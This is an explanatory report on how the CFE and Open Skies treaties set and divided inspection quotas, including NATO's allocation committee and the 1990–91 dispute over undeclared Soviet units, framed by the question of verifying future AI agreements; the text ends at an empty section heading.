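# Inspection quotas in the CFE and Open Skies treaties, and whether they could work for AI agreements

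## The two treaties and three ways to organise inspection

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) and the Treaty on Open Skies are arms control agreements that the members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated as the Cold War ended. Each came to have thirty or more member states, which inspected one another directly instead of relying on an international agency, as the main multilateral treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons do. Officers from one country counted tanks at another's barracks or photographed its territory from an aircraft, and the treaties fixed how many of these inspections or flights each country had to accept. An agreement to limit the development of AI with more than two members would also have to settle who visits the data centres.

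### What each treaty was for

CFE capped the heavy weapons an army would need for a surprise attack across Europe. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, sixteen from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact. Article IV of the official British text, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993), allowed each side 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The ceilings covered the members' land territory from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. The United States and Canada had no home territory in this area, so inspectors could visit their forces only in Europe.

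Every member sent the others a list of its units, their locations and their equipment, and inspectors compared the lists with what they found on the ground. They also watched members destroy their surplus equipment. Alexander Graef writes in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that the treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons, though he notes that estimates start at 50,000.

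The CFE treaty's members applied it provisionally from 17 July 1992, while three former Soviet republics had still to ratify it, and it took full effect on 9 November, so histories give two dates for its entry into force. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, and eight of its republics took its place, which raised the membership from 22 to 29, according to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*. The division of Czechoslovakia in 1993 made it 30. Russia withdrew in November 2023 and NATO's members suspended the treaty in response, so little more than the text remains. Ukraine has since suspended a 1996 supplement to the treaty, as Militarnyi reported in *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments* (2026).

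Open Skies gave each member the right to fly an unarmed aircraft, with cameras and other agreed sensors, over the whole territory of any other member, including Siberia and North America, which lay outside the CFE area. The treaty did not limit weapons. The host could not declare any part of its territory off-limits. Satellites can show as much as the flights or more, but the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* points out that not every member has them. The flights were also meant to help the armed forces of former enemies get to know one another. President Eisenhower proposed the idea to Moscow in 1955, the Soviet government rejected it as a cover for spying, and President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989.

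Twenty-seven states signed the Open Skies treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It entered into force on 1 January 2002, after Russia and Belarus had ratified it. Kyrgyzstan signed but never ratified it. Eight Baltic, Nordic and former Yugoslav states joined later, and by 2020 the treaty had 34 parties. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, but the remaining members have continued the flights. The local broadcaster RTV Slon reported in *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026) that Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry had announced a Romanian flight over the country for September 2026.

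### Who inspects whom

The simplest arrangement has two states inspecting each other. The United States and Russia did this under New START, their 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, by sending officials to each other's bases. Both governments could easily see whether the exchange was fair because they had the same inspection rights.

A central inspectorate is a standing international body whose own staff carry out inspections. The best known belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Member states deal with the body rather than with one another, even on small matters such as travel. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, for instance, a state would tell the treaty's Technical Secretariat the standing clearance number for aircraft that bring inspectors. CFE had a very similar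 clause, but each state had to send its number to every other state.

CFE and Open Skies lay between these arrangements. Both used a reciprocal quota system, in which states inspect one another with their own officials, as in a bilateral arrangement, but many states share one set of rules and agree in advance on the number of visits.

Treaties with many members need agreed numbers of inspections because the number of pairs of states grows much faster than the number of states. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 22 signatories of CFE made 231 pairs and its later 30 members made 435. If every pair had to settle its own terms, diplomats would have had to negotiate 435 separate agreements on the number of visits, the notice inspectors must give, the airports they may use and the buildings they may enter. If each of the 30 members had insisted on just one visit a year to every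 other member, each would have received 29, and there would have been 870 inspections a year, many of them between countries that had no dispute with each other.

A central inspectorate cuts the 435 relationships to thirty, one between each state and the inspectorate. But the members must first create the inspectorate, then pay for it and trust its staff with access to military sites. A quota system achieves a similar simplification by setting the number of inspections each host must accept. Portugal had to accept two Open Skies flights a year, regardless of who flew them or how many of the other 33 members wanted to. Adding another member would not by itself have raised that number.

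The drawback is that two flights are too few for 33 possible visitors. In any one year there are no visits between most pairs of states, so the members need some way to decide who goes, and the other countries have to rely on what the visitors report. Under Open Skies, every member received a report of each flight and could buy the pictures. CFE was more restrictive, because nobody could publish the findings of an inspection without the consent of the state that had carried it out. Within NATO, however, the allies planned their inspections so that all of them could share the results, according to a history of the American inspections on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website.

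### Passive and active quotas

The CFE treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* defines a state's passive quota as the number of inspections it "shall be obliged to receive within a specified time period", and its active quota as the number it has the right to conduct in such a period. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) defines the quotas similarly, but for observation flights.

The two treaties set their quotas on different bases. A CFE member's passive quota was a percentage of its objects of verification, the military units and sites it had declared as holding equipment limited by the treaty. Inspectors used most of the quota on these declared sites, where the host could not refuse them. They could use a small part of it for challenge inspections, in which they chose an area outside the declared sites to look for undeclared equipment. The host could refuse these inspections.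 Under Open Skies, the passive quota depended loosely on a country's size. The United States had a quota of 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together.

Suppose three states, A, B and C, sign a treaty modelled on Open Skies. A is the largest and agrees to accept four flights a year, while B and C agree to accept three each. B and C will each fly over A twice, which uses up A's passive quota of four. Open Skies requires equality within every pair, so A may fly twice over B and twice over C. B and C can each accept one more flight, and they fly once over each other. Each state may then conduct as many flights as it receives, which is four for A and three each for B and C.

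Because an active quota is only a right, a state can leave it unused. In 2009 the United States flew thirteen Open Skies missions, twelve over Russia and one over Ukraine, well short of its quota of 42. CFE had no rule requiring equality within pairs of states. A member could conduct many more inspections than it received, or none at all, if the allies sharing the work agreed.

### Delegates without inspectors

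Members of both treaties could raise disputes in a consultative body of national delegates that met in Vienna. CFE set up the Joint Consultative Group (JCG), and Open Skies set up the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC). The JCG considered compliance questions, tried to resolve disputes over the meaning of the text, and updated the lists of weapon types that counted under the treaty. It decided by consensus, which Article XVI defines as the absence of any objection by any state's representative, so a government accused of a breach could block a decision against itself.

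The OSCC did similar work for the flights. It met in plenary once a month, and the chair passed to another country every four months, according to the Embassy of Belarus in Austria's *Open skies consultative commission*. Unlike the JCG, it also had the important task of reviewing each year how many flights each member could make over each of the others.

Neither forum could send inspectors to a site. CFE inspectors had to be nationals of a member state and appear on a list of no more than 400 names that their government had sent to all the other members. Any of those members could have a name removed, and the government that had proposed it could not object. The state that requested an inspection controlled the team and paid for its travel to the host's border. Before leaving a site, the team gave the host a written report of the number and type of weapons it had seen, and the host could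 add comments.

The JCG had agreed the format of these reports, but it did not rule on each one. Every government judged for itself whether the figures amounted to a violation. It could also use its own satellites and other remote sensors, known in arms control treaties as national technical means, and other members had undertaken not to interfere with them. If the delegates in Vienna doubted a declaration, some government had to use one of its own inspections to check it. "There was no central monitor," according to the history at FAS, and the two groups into which CFE divided its members planned the inspections.

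### Fixed groups and optional groups

CFE and Open Skies both use the term "group of States Parties", but with quite different meanings. Article II of CFE fixed the groups by name, listing six states that had signed the Treaty of Warsaw and sixteen that belonged to the Treaty of Brussels or the Treaty of Washington, NATO's founding document. The weapons ceilings applied to each group as a whole, and each group decided how to divide its inspections among its members. The sixteen NATO states did so in their own Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC).

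Working with two groups greatly simplified the negotiation. Of the 231 pairs of signatories, 96 (six times sixteen) were pairs of states from opposing alliances, and everyone had come to negotiate because they feared an attack by the other alliance. The remaining 135 were pairs of allies. The negotiators could settle the balance between East and West much as two states would, and leave each alliance to bargain over the rest in private.

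Dividing states into two groups also tied the CFE treaty to the alliances of 1990. If a state announced plans to leave its group or join the other, any treaty member could demand an extraordinary conference of all members. The Warsaw Pact had already dissolved when inspections began in July 1992, so the eastern group was by then only a list of countries. Several of them later joined NATO, but the list stayed the same. Graef records this mismatch among Russia's stated reasons for leaving the treaty.

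Open Skies gave its quotas to individual states. Its rights and duties applied to each party "regardless of any membership in an alliance or regional group", as BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, put it. Two or more states could agree to form a group, either when they signed or later on six months' notice, and a member could leave on the same notice. Belarus and Russia formed a group and shared a quota. A state outside a group kept its own passive quota and negotiated in the OSCC for the flights it wanted to make.

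## How the CFE Treaty fixed the number of inspections a state had to accept

The CFE Treaty set every member's passive quota using the same percentages of declared objects of verification, so members did not bargain over quotas each year. They exchanged lists of their units and weapons when they signed the treaty, again within 30 days of its entry into force, and then every 15 December. Anyone could use the December lists to calculate the following year's quotas. The formulas are in Section II of the Protocol on Inspection, which FAS has put online.

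### What counted as one object

Most objects of verification were brigades, regiments or air wings that held weapons of the five types the treaty limited. A battalion or squadron counted separately if it was independent or based elsewhere. Storage sites, repair units, training establishments and airfields also counted if they normally held limited weapons and did not belong to a unit already counted. The negotiators set thresholds to exclude minor cases. An airfield, for instance, counted only if at least six combat aircraft or helicopters routinely flew from it.

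One base could contain several objects. If three regiments used the same barracks, inspectors needed three inspections to examine them all, though on each visit they could also walk through the areas the regiments shared.

Governments had some freedom in how they counted objects of verification. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, a commentary by American officials now on the Federation of American Scientists' website, notes that a state could treat battalions as part of their brigade if they lay within 15 kilometres of each other or of its headquarters. A state could therefore list a brigade with three outlying battalions as one object or as several. Listing it as one lowered the quota, but inspectors could then visit all the brigade's battalions in a single inspection.

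Koulik and Kokoski (1991) report in *Verification of the CFE Treaty* that NATO wanted to set inspection quotas with a formula based on each country's area and the number of treaty-limited weapons there. The Warsaw Pact wanted to count military units, storage sites and training camps. Its negotiators complained that NATO's formula would give the West 900 days of inspection a year and the East only 400. The final rule was close to the eastern proposal. Its weakness is that a government can lower its quota by reorganising its army into fewer units, without giving up any weapons.

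By February 1991 the 22 signatories had declared 3,406 objects, according to Koulik and Kokoski. The Soviet Union had 910, Germany 470, France 236 and the United States 169, counting only its forces in Europe. Luxembourg had two and Iceland had none.

### The percentages

In the first 120 days after the treaty took effect, each member had to accept a number of inspections equal to 20% of its objects, so that the others could check the opening declarations. The quota then fell to 10% a year for three years, while members destroyed their surplus weapons. Visits to watch the destruction did not count toward the quota, and the host could not refuse them. For the next 120 days the quota returned to 20%, so that members could check that everyone had made the required cuts. After that it was 15% a year for as long as the treaty lasted.

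Suppose a state has 400 objects, all on its own territory, and hosts no foreign forces. Its quotas would be as follows.

| Period | Share of objects | Inspections to accept | Of these, challenge inspections (at most) | Inspections by any one state (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 80 | 12 | 40 |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 40 | 6 | 20 |
| Next 120 days | 20% | 80 | 12 | 40 |
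| Every year after that | 15% | 60 | 13 | 30 |

Two of the periods last only four months, so the inspection rates differ more than the percentages do. Eighty inspections in 120 days is a new one every day and a half, while forty in a year is about one every nine days.

Challenge inspections counted toward the same quota. They could make up no more than 15% of the inspections a state had to accept on its territory, or 23% in the final period. In the example, 23% of 60 is 13.8. The protocol had no rule for rounding, but the American officials argued that states should round a quota down because the text required a number of inspections "not to exceed" it. By that logic, the limit would be 13 challenge inspections. Other states could inspect declared sites instead of using the challenge share.

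Every state with objects had to accept at least one declared site inspection a year, even if 20 per cent of its objects came to less than one. Luxembourg, for example, had two objects, which gave a figure of 0.4, but it still had to accept one inspection. Every state with territory in the treaty area also had to accept at least one challenge inspection a year, even if, like Iceland, it had no objects.

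### Limits on how the quota could be used

No state had to accept more than half of its quota from the same inspecting state in a calendar year. In the example, one country could therefore carry out at most 30 of the 60 inspections in the final period. The American officials thought this would mainly restrain the Soviet Union, which might otherwise have concentrated its inspections on a single NATO country. They also noticed that the limit applied to calendar years but the quotas applied to treaty periods, and they expected that the JCG might have to reconcile the two.

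Other limits protected hosts from having too many inspectors at once. Only one team could be at a site at a time. A state did not have to accept more than two teams inspecting on its territory at once, or 2% of the inspections due there in that period if that was higher. A second limit, with the same numbers, covered its forces wherever they were. Two per cent exceeds two only when a state has to accept more than 100 inspections, so the exception mattered for the Soviet Union and perhaps Germany. With 910 objects, the Soviet Union had a quota of 182 for the first 120 days, and 2% of that is 3.64. The American officials thought that states should round this up, which would have allowed four teams to inspect Soviet forces at once. No more than two of them could be in the same Soviet military district.

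These limits could restrict inspections as much as the quota itself. The state with 400 objects had to accept 80 inspections in the first 120 days, but only two teams at a time. NATO's planners divided their inspection schedule into three-day blocks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NATO's VCC*. There are 40 blocks in 120 days, so two teams that each did one inspection per block, without a break, would complete exactly 80. If they lost a block to bad weather or a late aircraft, they could use the full quota only by working faster in the others.

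A team could save time by inspecting several sites on one trip. It could spend 48 hours in the country for its first inspection and 36 more for each further one, up to a total of ten days. Six inspections, for example, allowed 228 hours, or nine and a half days. The formula prevented a team from staying for a week to inspect one regiment, but a fast team could still fit in more inspections than the formula required. Travel time beyond nine hours between sites did not count, so a host could not use up the team's allowance by driving slowly.

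### Forces stationed abroad

In 1990 many of the weapons in the treaty area belonged to armies stationed abroad. American, British and other allied units were in West Germany, and Soviet units were in several Eastern European countries. The negotiators had to decide whose quota an inspection of such a unit would count against.

The CFE Treaty counted each inspection against the quota of the state that owned the inspected unit. An inspection of an American brigade in Germany therefore counted toward the American quota, not the German one. For the same reason, a state's quota took into account its own objects of verification throughout the treaty area, including those abroad, but not foreign ones on its soil.

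With a quota based only on ownership, inspectors could have used a country's whole quota on its home territory, including the part that came from its units abroad. They could also have gone to Germany and inspected only American forces. The protocol therefore also capped the number of inspections in each territory. The cap used the same percentage as the quota but applied it to all the objects there, domestic and foreign. Within that cap, each foreign army's share of the inspections could not exceed its share of the objects in the country.

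The Federation of American Scientists commentary gives a hypothetical example for the first 120 days. Germany has 300 objects, and four allies have 50 each on German soil. Germany's own quota is 60 inspections, or 20% of its 300 objects. The ceiling for German territory is 100, or 20% of all 500 objects. Each ally has a tenth of the objects, so it can receive at most ten inspections there. German territory would receive 100 inspections only if the other side used the full allowance for German units and for each ally's units.

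In another invented case, the Soviet Union has 500 objects, 400 of them on its own territory. Its quota is 100 inspections, but inspectors may conduct only 80 of them there. To use the other 20, they have to visit Soviet units in other countries.

Challenge inspections targeted an area of land rather than a declared unit. They therefore always counted against the quota of the state whose territory it was, even if the inspectors wanted to see a building that another state's army used. The United States and Canada had no challenge quota because they had no territory in the treaty area.

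The owner of a unit also took charge of the escorts. Where only foreign weapons were present, an officer of the foreign army led the escort team while the inspectors were on the site. If a site held weapons of both the host and a foreign army, both countries supplied escorts, and each was responsible for its own equipment. If Germany accepted a Soviet officer whom the United States had struck from the list of inspectors, Germany would have to let him into the country, but the Americans could keep him out of their base.

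### A declared site inspection from notice to report

Suppose Britain wants to inspect a Hungarian tank regiment. It notifies Hungary at least 36 hours before its team arrives. The notice gives the airport or border crossing, the arrival time, the inspectors' names and passport numbers, the language they will use, the likely number of inspections and the type of the first one. It does not name the site. Hungary has three hours to acknowledge the notice and must send copies to all other members.

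Hungarian escorts meet the team of up to nine inspectors and examine its equipment. The inspectors may bring binoculars, cameras, tape measures, night vision devices, dictaphones and laptops. They need Hungary's approval for any other equipment. From this point Hungary provides food, lodging and transport.

The team names the site between one and 16 hours after landing, at a time set by the notice. Hungary may not refuse the inspection, and can delay it only because of an event outside its control or because too many teams are already at work. It has up to six hours to prepare the site and must bring the inspectors there within nine hours after they name it, or 15 if the terrain is difficult. Hungary therefore knows for a day and a half or more that inspectors are coming, but learns where they are going only hours before they arrive. It can still narrow the possibilities, because each declared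 site has its own designated points of entry and the team must normally land at one of those assigned to the first site it will inspect.

At the base the team receives a plan showing the boundaries, the main buildings and roads, and the area that belongs to each object. It has half an hour to choose the object it will inspect. The Hungarians then give a briefing of no more than an hour on how many limited weapons are present and where they are. If the number differs from the last declaration, they must explain why, including where any missing tanks are, or where extra ones came from and how long they will stay. If more than 15% of the declared weapons are absent, the team may then go to the place where Hungary says they are.

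The inspectors then have up to 48 hours at the site and may split into as many as three groups. They can enter any building where limited weapons are normally present, and they count the weapons and note their type. The Hungarians may cover sensitive equipment. They may also refuse entry to buildings whose only entrances are personnel doors no more than two metres wide, presumably because a tank would not fit through one. They may declare certain places and objects sensitive and close them to the inspectors, but they must then say whether any limited weapons are inside. If there are any, the Hungarians must show or declare them and take steps to satisfy the team that there are no more than the stated number. On a site of at least 20 square kilometres, the team can normally ask for a helicopter flight of up to an hour.

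If the two sides disagree about a fact, they try to settle it on the spot. The inspectors can take measurements, which a member of each team confirms immediately. They can also record an unresolved question with an instant camera and attach the picture to their report. The inspection ends when both sides have signed the report. By then the inspectors must have told their escorts which site, if any, they want to inspect next.

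### Challenge inspections and the right to refuse

A challenge inspection began with the same 36 hours' notice. After arriving, the team specified an area of no more than 65 square kilometres, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart. The area could be anywhere in the country's part of the treaty zone except the declared sites and the places where members were destroying or converting weapons. The team could also name a building it wanted to see.

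The host then had two hours to accept or refuse. If it accepted, the times for preparation and travel were the same as for a declared site, but the inspectors could stay for only 24 hours. The host could delay their access to parts of the area, but if the delay exceeded four hours, the inspectors could cancel the inspection without losing any of their quota.

A host that used its right of refusal under Section VIII of the protocol had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists commentary. The protocol did not define this assurance. The inspecting state lost nothing by the refusal, and its team could choose another area, go to a declared site or end the visit.

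The right to refuse a challenge inspection conflicted with the duty to accept at least one a year. The American officials reconciled the two rules by saying that a government could refuse any particular request, but would accept at least one a year if it acted in good faith. They considered consistent refusals a sign of bad faith. They also called the challenge quota the maximum that a state "could likely be expected to accept".

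Refusing a challenge inspection did not reduce the total number of inspections a state received, since other members could apply the unused challenge share to its declared sites. But refusing did let the state keep inspectors away from a particular place, which a government with undeclared tanks would have had good reason to do.

### The missing Soviet objects

Each government counted its own objects, which made a large difference in the first exchange of lists, in November 1990. During the negotiations, American authorities had estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,500 objects, and Soviet negotiators had confirmed the figure for planning purposes, but the Soviet list contained only about 900. Colonel Lawrence Kelley, who was chief of operations for the American inspectors in Europe, recalled this in an interview on the Federation of American Scientists site.

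At the 20% rate, the Soviet quota for the first 120 days fell from 300 inspections to 180. At the 15% rate in the final period, it would have been 135 a year instead of 225. The American inspection agency cut its planned number of teams from 16 to eight, which Kelley regretted because it left him with no reserve.

American planners had expected to carry out between 60 and 150 inspections in the first period, but they reduced this to about 45. A history on the Federation of American Scientists site gives three reasons. The Soviet list of objects had shrunk, by a third according to the history, though Kelley's round figures imply 40%. German unification had turned East German bases into the bases of an ally, and NATO members had agreed not to inspect one another. The other allies had also claimed more of the inspections than Washington expected.

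Moscow had shortened the list in two ways. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved thousands of weapons from Central Europe to the land beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. This was legal, though other governments asked whether it was a way round the agreement. According to Soviet figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!*, the number of tanks in the treaty area fell from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694 in November 1990.

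The Soviet command also transferred three motorised rifle divisions to the naval infantry and the coastal defence forces, and claimed that the treaty did not cover naval forces. A division contained only a handful of regiments, so the transfers probably account for a small part of the 600 missing objects and the withdrawals for much more. But the transfers caused the bigger dispute, because the weapons were still in the treaty area. If the other members had accepted this claim, any member could have taken tanks out of the count by assigning them to its navy.

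The treaty was not yet in force, so inspectors could not settle the matter and governments had to rely on satellites and diplomacy. At first the United States and some of its allies suspected a gap of 20,000 to 40,000 weapons in the Soviet figures. In January 1991 American intelligence lowered the estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000, and the argument about totals faded, but the dispute over the navy continued. In February the Soviet Union corrected its data but still left out almost 5,500 weapons in naval infantry, coastal defence, rocket and civil defence forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading of the treaty.

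The United States used ratification as leverage. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Secretary of State James Baker recommended keeping the treaty from the Senate and that the White House agreed. The Joint Consultative Group (JCG) met almost continuously from November 1990, but the solution came from talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. In May 1991 General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, brought new proposals to Washington. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that the two powers were settling a treaty of 22 states between themselves.

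### How the disputes were settled

At a meeting of the signatories in Vienna on 14 June 1991, the Soviet government made a legally binding statement, which the other 21 states accepted. Neither side had to give up its interpretation of the treaty. The Soviet Union could keep weapons in its naval infantry and coastal defence forces, but only up to the numbers held there when the treaty was signed. Those were 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It also had to make equal cuts elsewhere, beyond those the treaty already required, so that its total including the naval units stayed within the treaty's ceilings.

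According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary on the statements, the Soviet Union would destroy or convert half of the 933 extra tanks inside the treaty area, under the normal rules. It could withdraw the other half and destroy an equal number of tanks beyond the Urals. When American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 is 466.5, the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up to 467. The parties divided the artillery cuts in the same way. The Soviet army could keep 753 of the armoured vehicles if it replaced some of their seats with ammunition racks, which took them out of the category that the treaty limited. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which guarded nuclear missiles, could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the Soviet total.

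This solved the problem for the weapons ceilings but not for the inspection quotas. The naval infantry and coastal defence units still did not count as objects of verification, so they did not increase the number of inspections the Soviet Union had to accept. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, other members could visit them only through challenge inspections. The agreement made clear that the units were open to challenge inspections, but those inspections came out of the same Soviet quota and could make up only a small part of it.

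Also on 14 June, the Soviet representative made a separate pledge in the JCG to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. This pledge was weaker because it was binding politically but not legally, and it gave other members no right to inspect the work. Moscow promised only "sufficient visible evidence", which meant leaving the results where satellites could see them.

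Russia inherited the Soviet pledge but did not meet it on time. As the deadline approached, a Russian general said that the money had run out and asked for an extension to the end of 1998. By his figures, which the Jamestown Foundation reported, Russia had destroyed 1,141 tanks, 608 armoured vehicles and 2,709 artillery pieces, or 31% of the total. The foundation also reported that in 1996 Moscow agreed to honour the pledge as part of a wider settlement with the other CFE members.

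## How each group divided its inspections among its members

A passive quota fixed how many inspections a state had to accept, but not who would carry them out. The treaty's Protocol on Inspection gave every member the right to inspect any other. Apart from limiting inspections within a group, it made dividing the inspections among members "the responsibility solely of each group of States Parties". Each state had to notify all the others of its active quota, the number of inspections it could carry out. The first notice was due within 120 days of signature and the second within 60 days of the treaty's entry into force. Later notices were due by 15 January, a month after the yearly exchange of lists.

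The negotiators also left open how many inspections a group could conduct in total. They could not agree on a formula, according to the American officials' commentary on the Federation of American Scientists website, and the United States in particular wanted to be free to decide how to divide the inspections within NATO. NATO's total would generally equal the eastern group's passive quota, according to *Inspections and Verification*, a congressional document on the same site. But eastern states could also inspect one another, and those inspections counted against the same quota, so NATO could not know its exact total in advance.

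NATO therefore treated the notified active quotas as statements of intent. If the allies announced more inspections than the eastern states had to accept, the quotas would run out before some allies had their turn. If they announced fewer, they would have to amend their figures to carry out more.

### NATO's committee and its formula

NATO divided its inspections through the Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC), which it set up in May 1990, six months before the CFE treaty was signed. General John Galvin, the senior American commander in Europe, had pressed for it so that the alliance could coordinate training and scheduling. Each of the sixteen allies had two representatives on the committee. NATO (1993) described it as unique in the alliance because its members came from both foreign and defence ministries.

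The VCC usually met once a month and decided everything by consensus, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. Luxembourg, with two objects of verification, could therefore block a division of the inspections as easily as the United States could. A small staff, the Verification and Implementation Coordination Section, prepared the schedules, and its head chaired most of the meetings.

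The committee began with a simple formula:

Ally's active quota = (ally's passive quota ÷ NATO's total passive quota) × eastern group's total passive quota

The allies had 251 inspections to share in the first 120 days. The United States had 8% of NATO's passive quota, so the formula would have given it about 20. It received 45, or 18%, after "much haggling and bargaining", according to the history at FAS.

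Each country's passive quota was proportional to its number of objects of verification, so the lists of February 1991 show roughly what the formula would have given other allies. Koulik and Kokoski reproduced these lists in their study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

| Ally | Objects of verification | Share of NATO's objects | Inspections under the formula, out of 251 |
|---|---|---|---|
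| Germany | 470 | 24.7% | 62 |
| France | 236 | 12.4% | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 11.8% | 30 |
| United States | 169 | 8.9% | 22 |
| Portugal | 28 | 1.5% | 4 |
| Canada | 13 | 0.7% | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Iceland | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The American figure is slightly higher here than in the history, which probably used later lists.

Under the formula, a country with many units in the treaty area had to accept many inspections and could conduct many of its own. NATO as a whole had to accept more inspections than it could conduct, because it had more objects than the eastern group. On the 1991 lists, the allies had to accept about 380 inspections in the first 120 days, so an average ally could conduct two for every three it might receive. The United States had a better ratio, since it had to accept about 34 and could conduct 45.

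### The argument over the American share

The American delegates argued that objects of verification were a poor measure of what their country contributed to NATO, because the treaty counted only forces in Europe and most of the American army was elsewhere. They also pointed to their experience under the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The two countries had been inspecting each other since 1988 and had carried out more than 400 inspections by the time CFE was signed. Most of the other allies had taken part only in occasional visits to military exercises. The United States also had the money and aircraft to send out many teams.

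The European allies replied that the United States was one of sixteen members. The treaty dealt with the security of their own continent, and they wanted to help verify compliance. Most of them claimed their share of the inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, American planners had assumed that their teams would conduct between 20% and 50% of NATO's inspections in the opening period. The final American share was more than double what the formula gave, but below 20%.

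The American agency's historian wrote this account. Its Federation of American Scientists notes cite the agency's briefing papers and a 1994 speech by Necil Nedimoglu, the head of the VCC's staff, so it covers the American case in more detail than the European one.

Because NATO's total was fixed, the 25 extra American inspections had to come from other allies. Germany was to lead 20% of NATO's inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. That is about 50 of 251, or 12 fewer than the formula would have given it using the 1991 lists. Some smaller allies gave up inspections willingly.

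### Inspections in exchange for seats

A country with few objects of verification had little reason to maintain a full inspection team. Several allies set up only a small section of treaty experts and did not want to pay for training and travel. They gave their inspections to the United States on condition that their own inspectors could join the American teams.

The protocol allowed a state to transfer part of its active quota to another state, and anyone on an accepted list of inspectors to join another country's team.

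The exchange let the United States send out more teams, and let a small ally see an eastern base for itself without organising the visit. But the ally had to let the leading state decide which base to visit and when.

The allies also pooled their results through the VCC, which kept a common database and helped governments compare inspectors' findings with the eastern states' declarations. An ally with four inspections of its own could read the reports of all 251, which made the size of its share less important. The allies still competed hard for the inspections they wanted most, so they evidently valued carrying out inspections themselves.

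### The timetable

Even after the total was divided, allies could still send teams to the same country on the same day. A country or Soviet military district normally had to accept only two teams at once, so if four allies had arrived in Hungary on the same day, two would have had to wait. NATO had only 120 days to complete its 251 inspections, an average of more than two a day, so it had little time for such delays.

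In December 1990 the VCC considered a grid proposed by Colonel John Reppert of the American inspection agency. The grid had the eastern states and the Soviet military districts along one side and three-day blocks along the other. Each ally would sign up to inspect a particular country or district in a particular block. The VCC's staff would then compare the requests and negotiate with the allies wherever too many wanted the same slot. The committee adopted the grid after long discussions.

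Suppose, as a simplified example, that three allies want to inspect Poland in the first block, and Poland accepts two teams at a time. The staff asks one of the three to take Poland in the second block or to go to Bulgaria in the first. If none agrees, the committee has to find a solution that all sixteen allies can accept. Each ally chose the base for its own slot, so no other government had to know the choice until the team landed. This made the host less likely to find out early.

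Most allies wanted to inspect Russia. Ukraine was the next most popular, and the other eastern states attracted much less interest. In July 1992 Russia declared 503 objects of verification, which gave it a quota of about 100 inspections for the first 120 days. An equal division would have given each of the sixteen allies about six. The VCC had to ration the Russian inspections so that every ally had some chance to visit the countries that mattered to it, and some allies had to accept inspections they wanted less.

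The committee was still using similar methods fifteen years later. In December 2007, just after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the allies met to divide the next year's inspections. A leaked cable from the US Mission to NATO, *RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007), describes the meeting. For countries other than Russia, the chair proposed one inspection for each ally and eight more for a list of nine, mostly larger, allies. Because the list was one inspection short, the committee dropped Romania from it, as Romania ranked lowest on a chart the allies had agreed on earlier.

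The allies then bid for some additional inspections, including three in Ukraine listed in the cable as "paid". They also divided the inspections in Russia, using the previous year's data. Germany suggested waiting, since nobody knew whether Russia would admit the teams, but gave way when Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey objected. The United States received six of these inspections and could have up to four more if no other ally claimed them. Competition for Russian inspections had apparently eased by then, perhaps because the allies doubted the inspections would take place.

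### Inspecting members of the same group

A state could inspect any other member of its own group up to five times a year. Each inspection counted against the inspected state's passive quota, which left the other group one fewer inspection of that state.

NATO's members agreed not to inspect one another, so the eastern states could use their whole passive quota. After German unification, they agreed that only Germany would inspect the Soviet forces still stationed in the former East Germany.

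The limit of five was meant to stop a group from shielding its members with friendly inspections, but it was a weak safeguard. Koulik and Kokoski calculated for SIPRI that the six eastern states could in principle inspect one another 150 times a year, if each made five visits to each of the other five. That was about equal to the group's entire yearly quota while members were destroying their surplus weapons.

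The quotas would have kept the real number lower. At the 10% rate for those years, the five smaller eastern states had to accept only 57 inspections among them, and their partners could have used all 57. The Soviet Union had to accept 91, and its partners could have used 25. That would have left NATO with 66 inspections a year, all of Soviet forces, instead of 148.

The limit became even weaker when the eastern group grew. By 1993 it had fourteen members, so each could receive up to 65 inspections a year from the other thirteen, more than Russia's entire quota of about 50 a year on its 1992 list. The treaty's remaining protection was a clause that forbade members to use inspections within a group to evade verification. The parties could raise a suspected abuse in the Joint Consultative Group (JCG), which decided by consensus. The eastern states do not seem to have used this loophole, and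 after 1991 they no longer had a common alliance to protect.

### The eastern group after the Warsaw Pact

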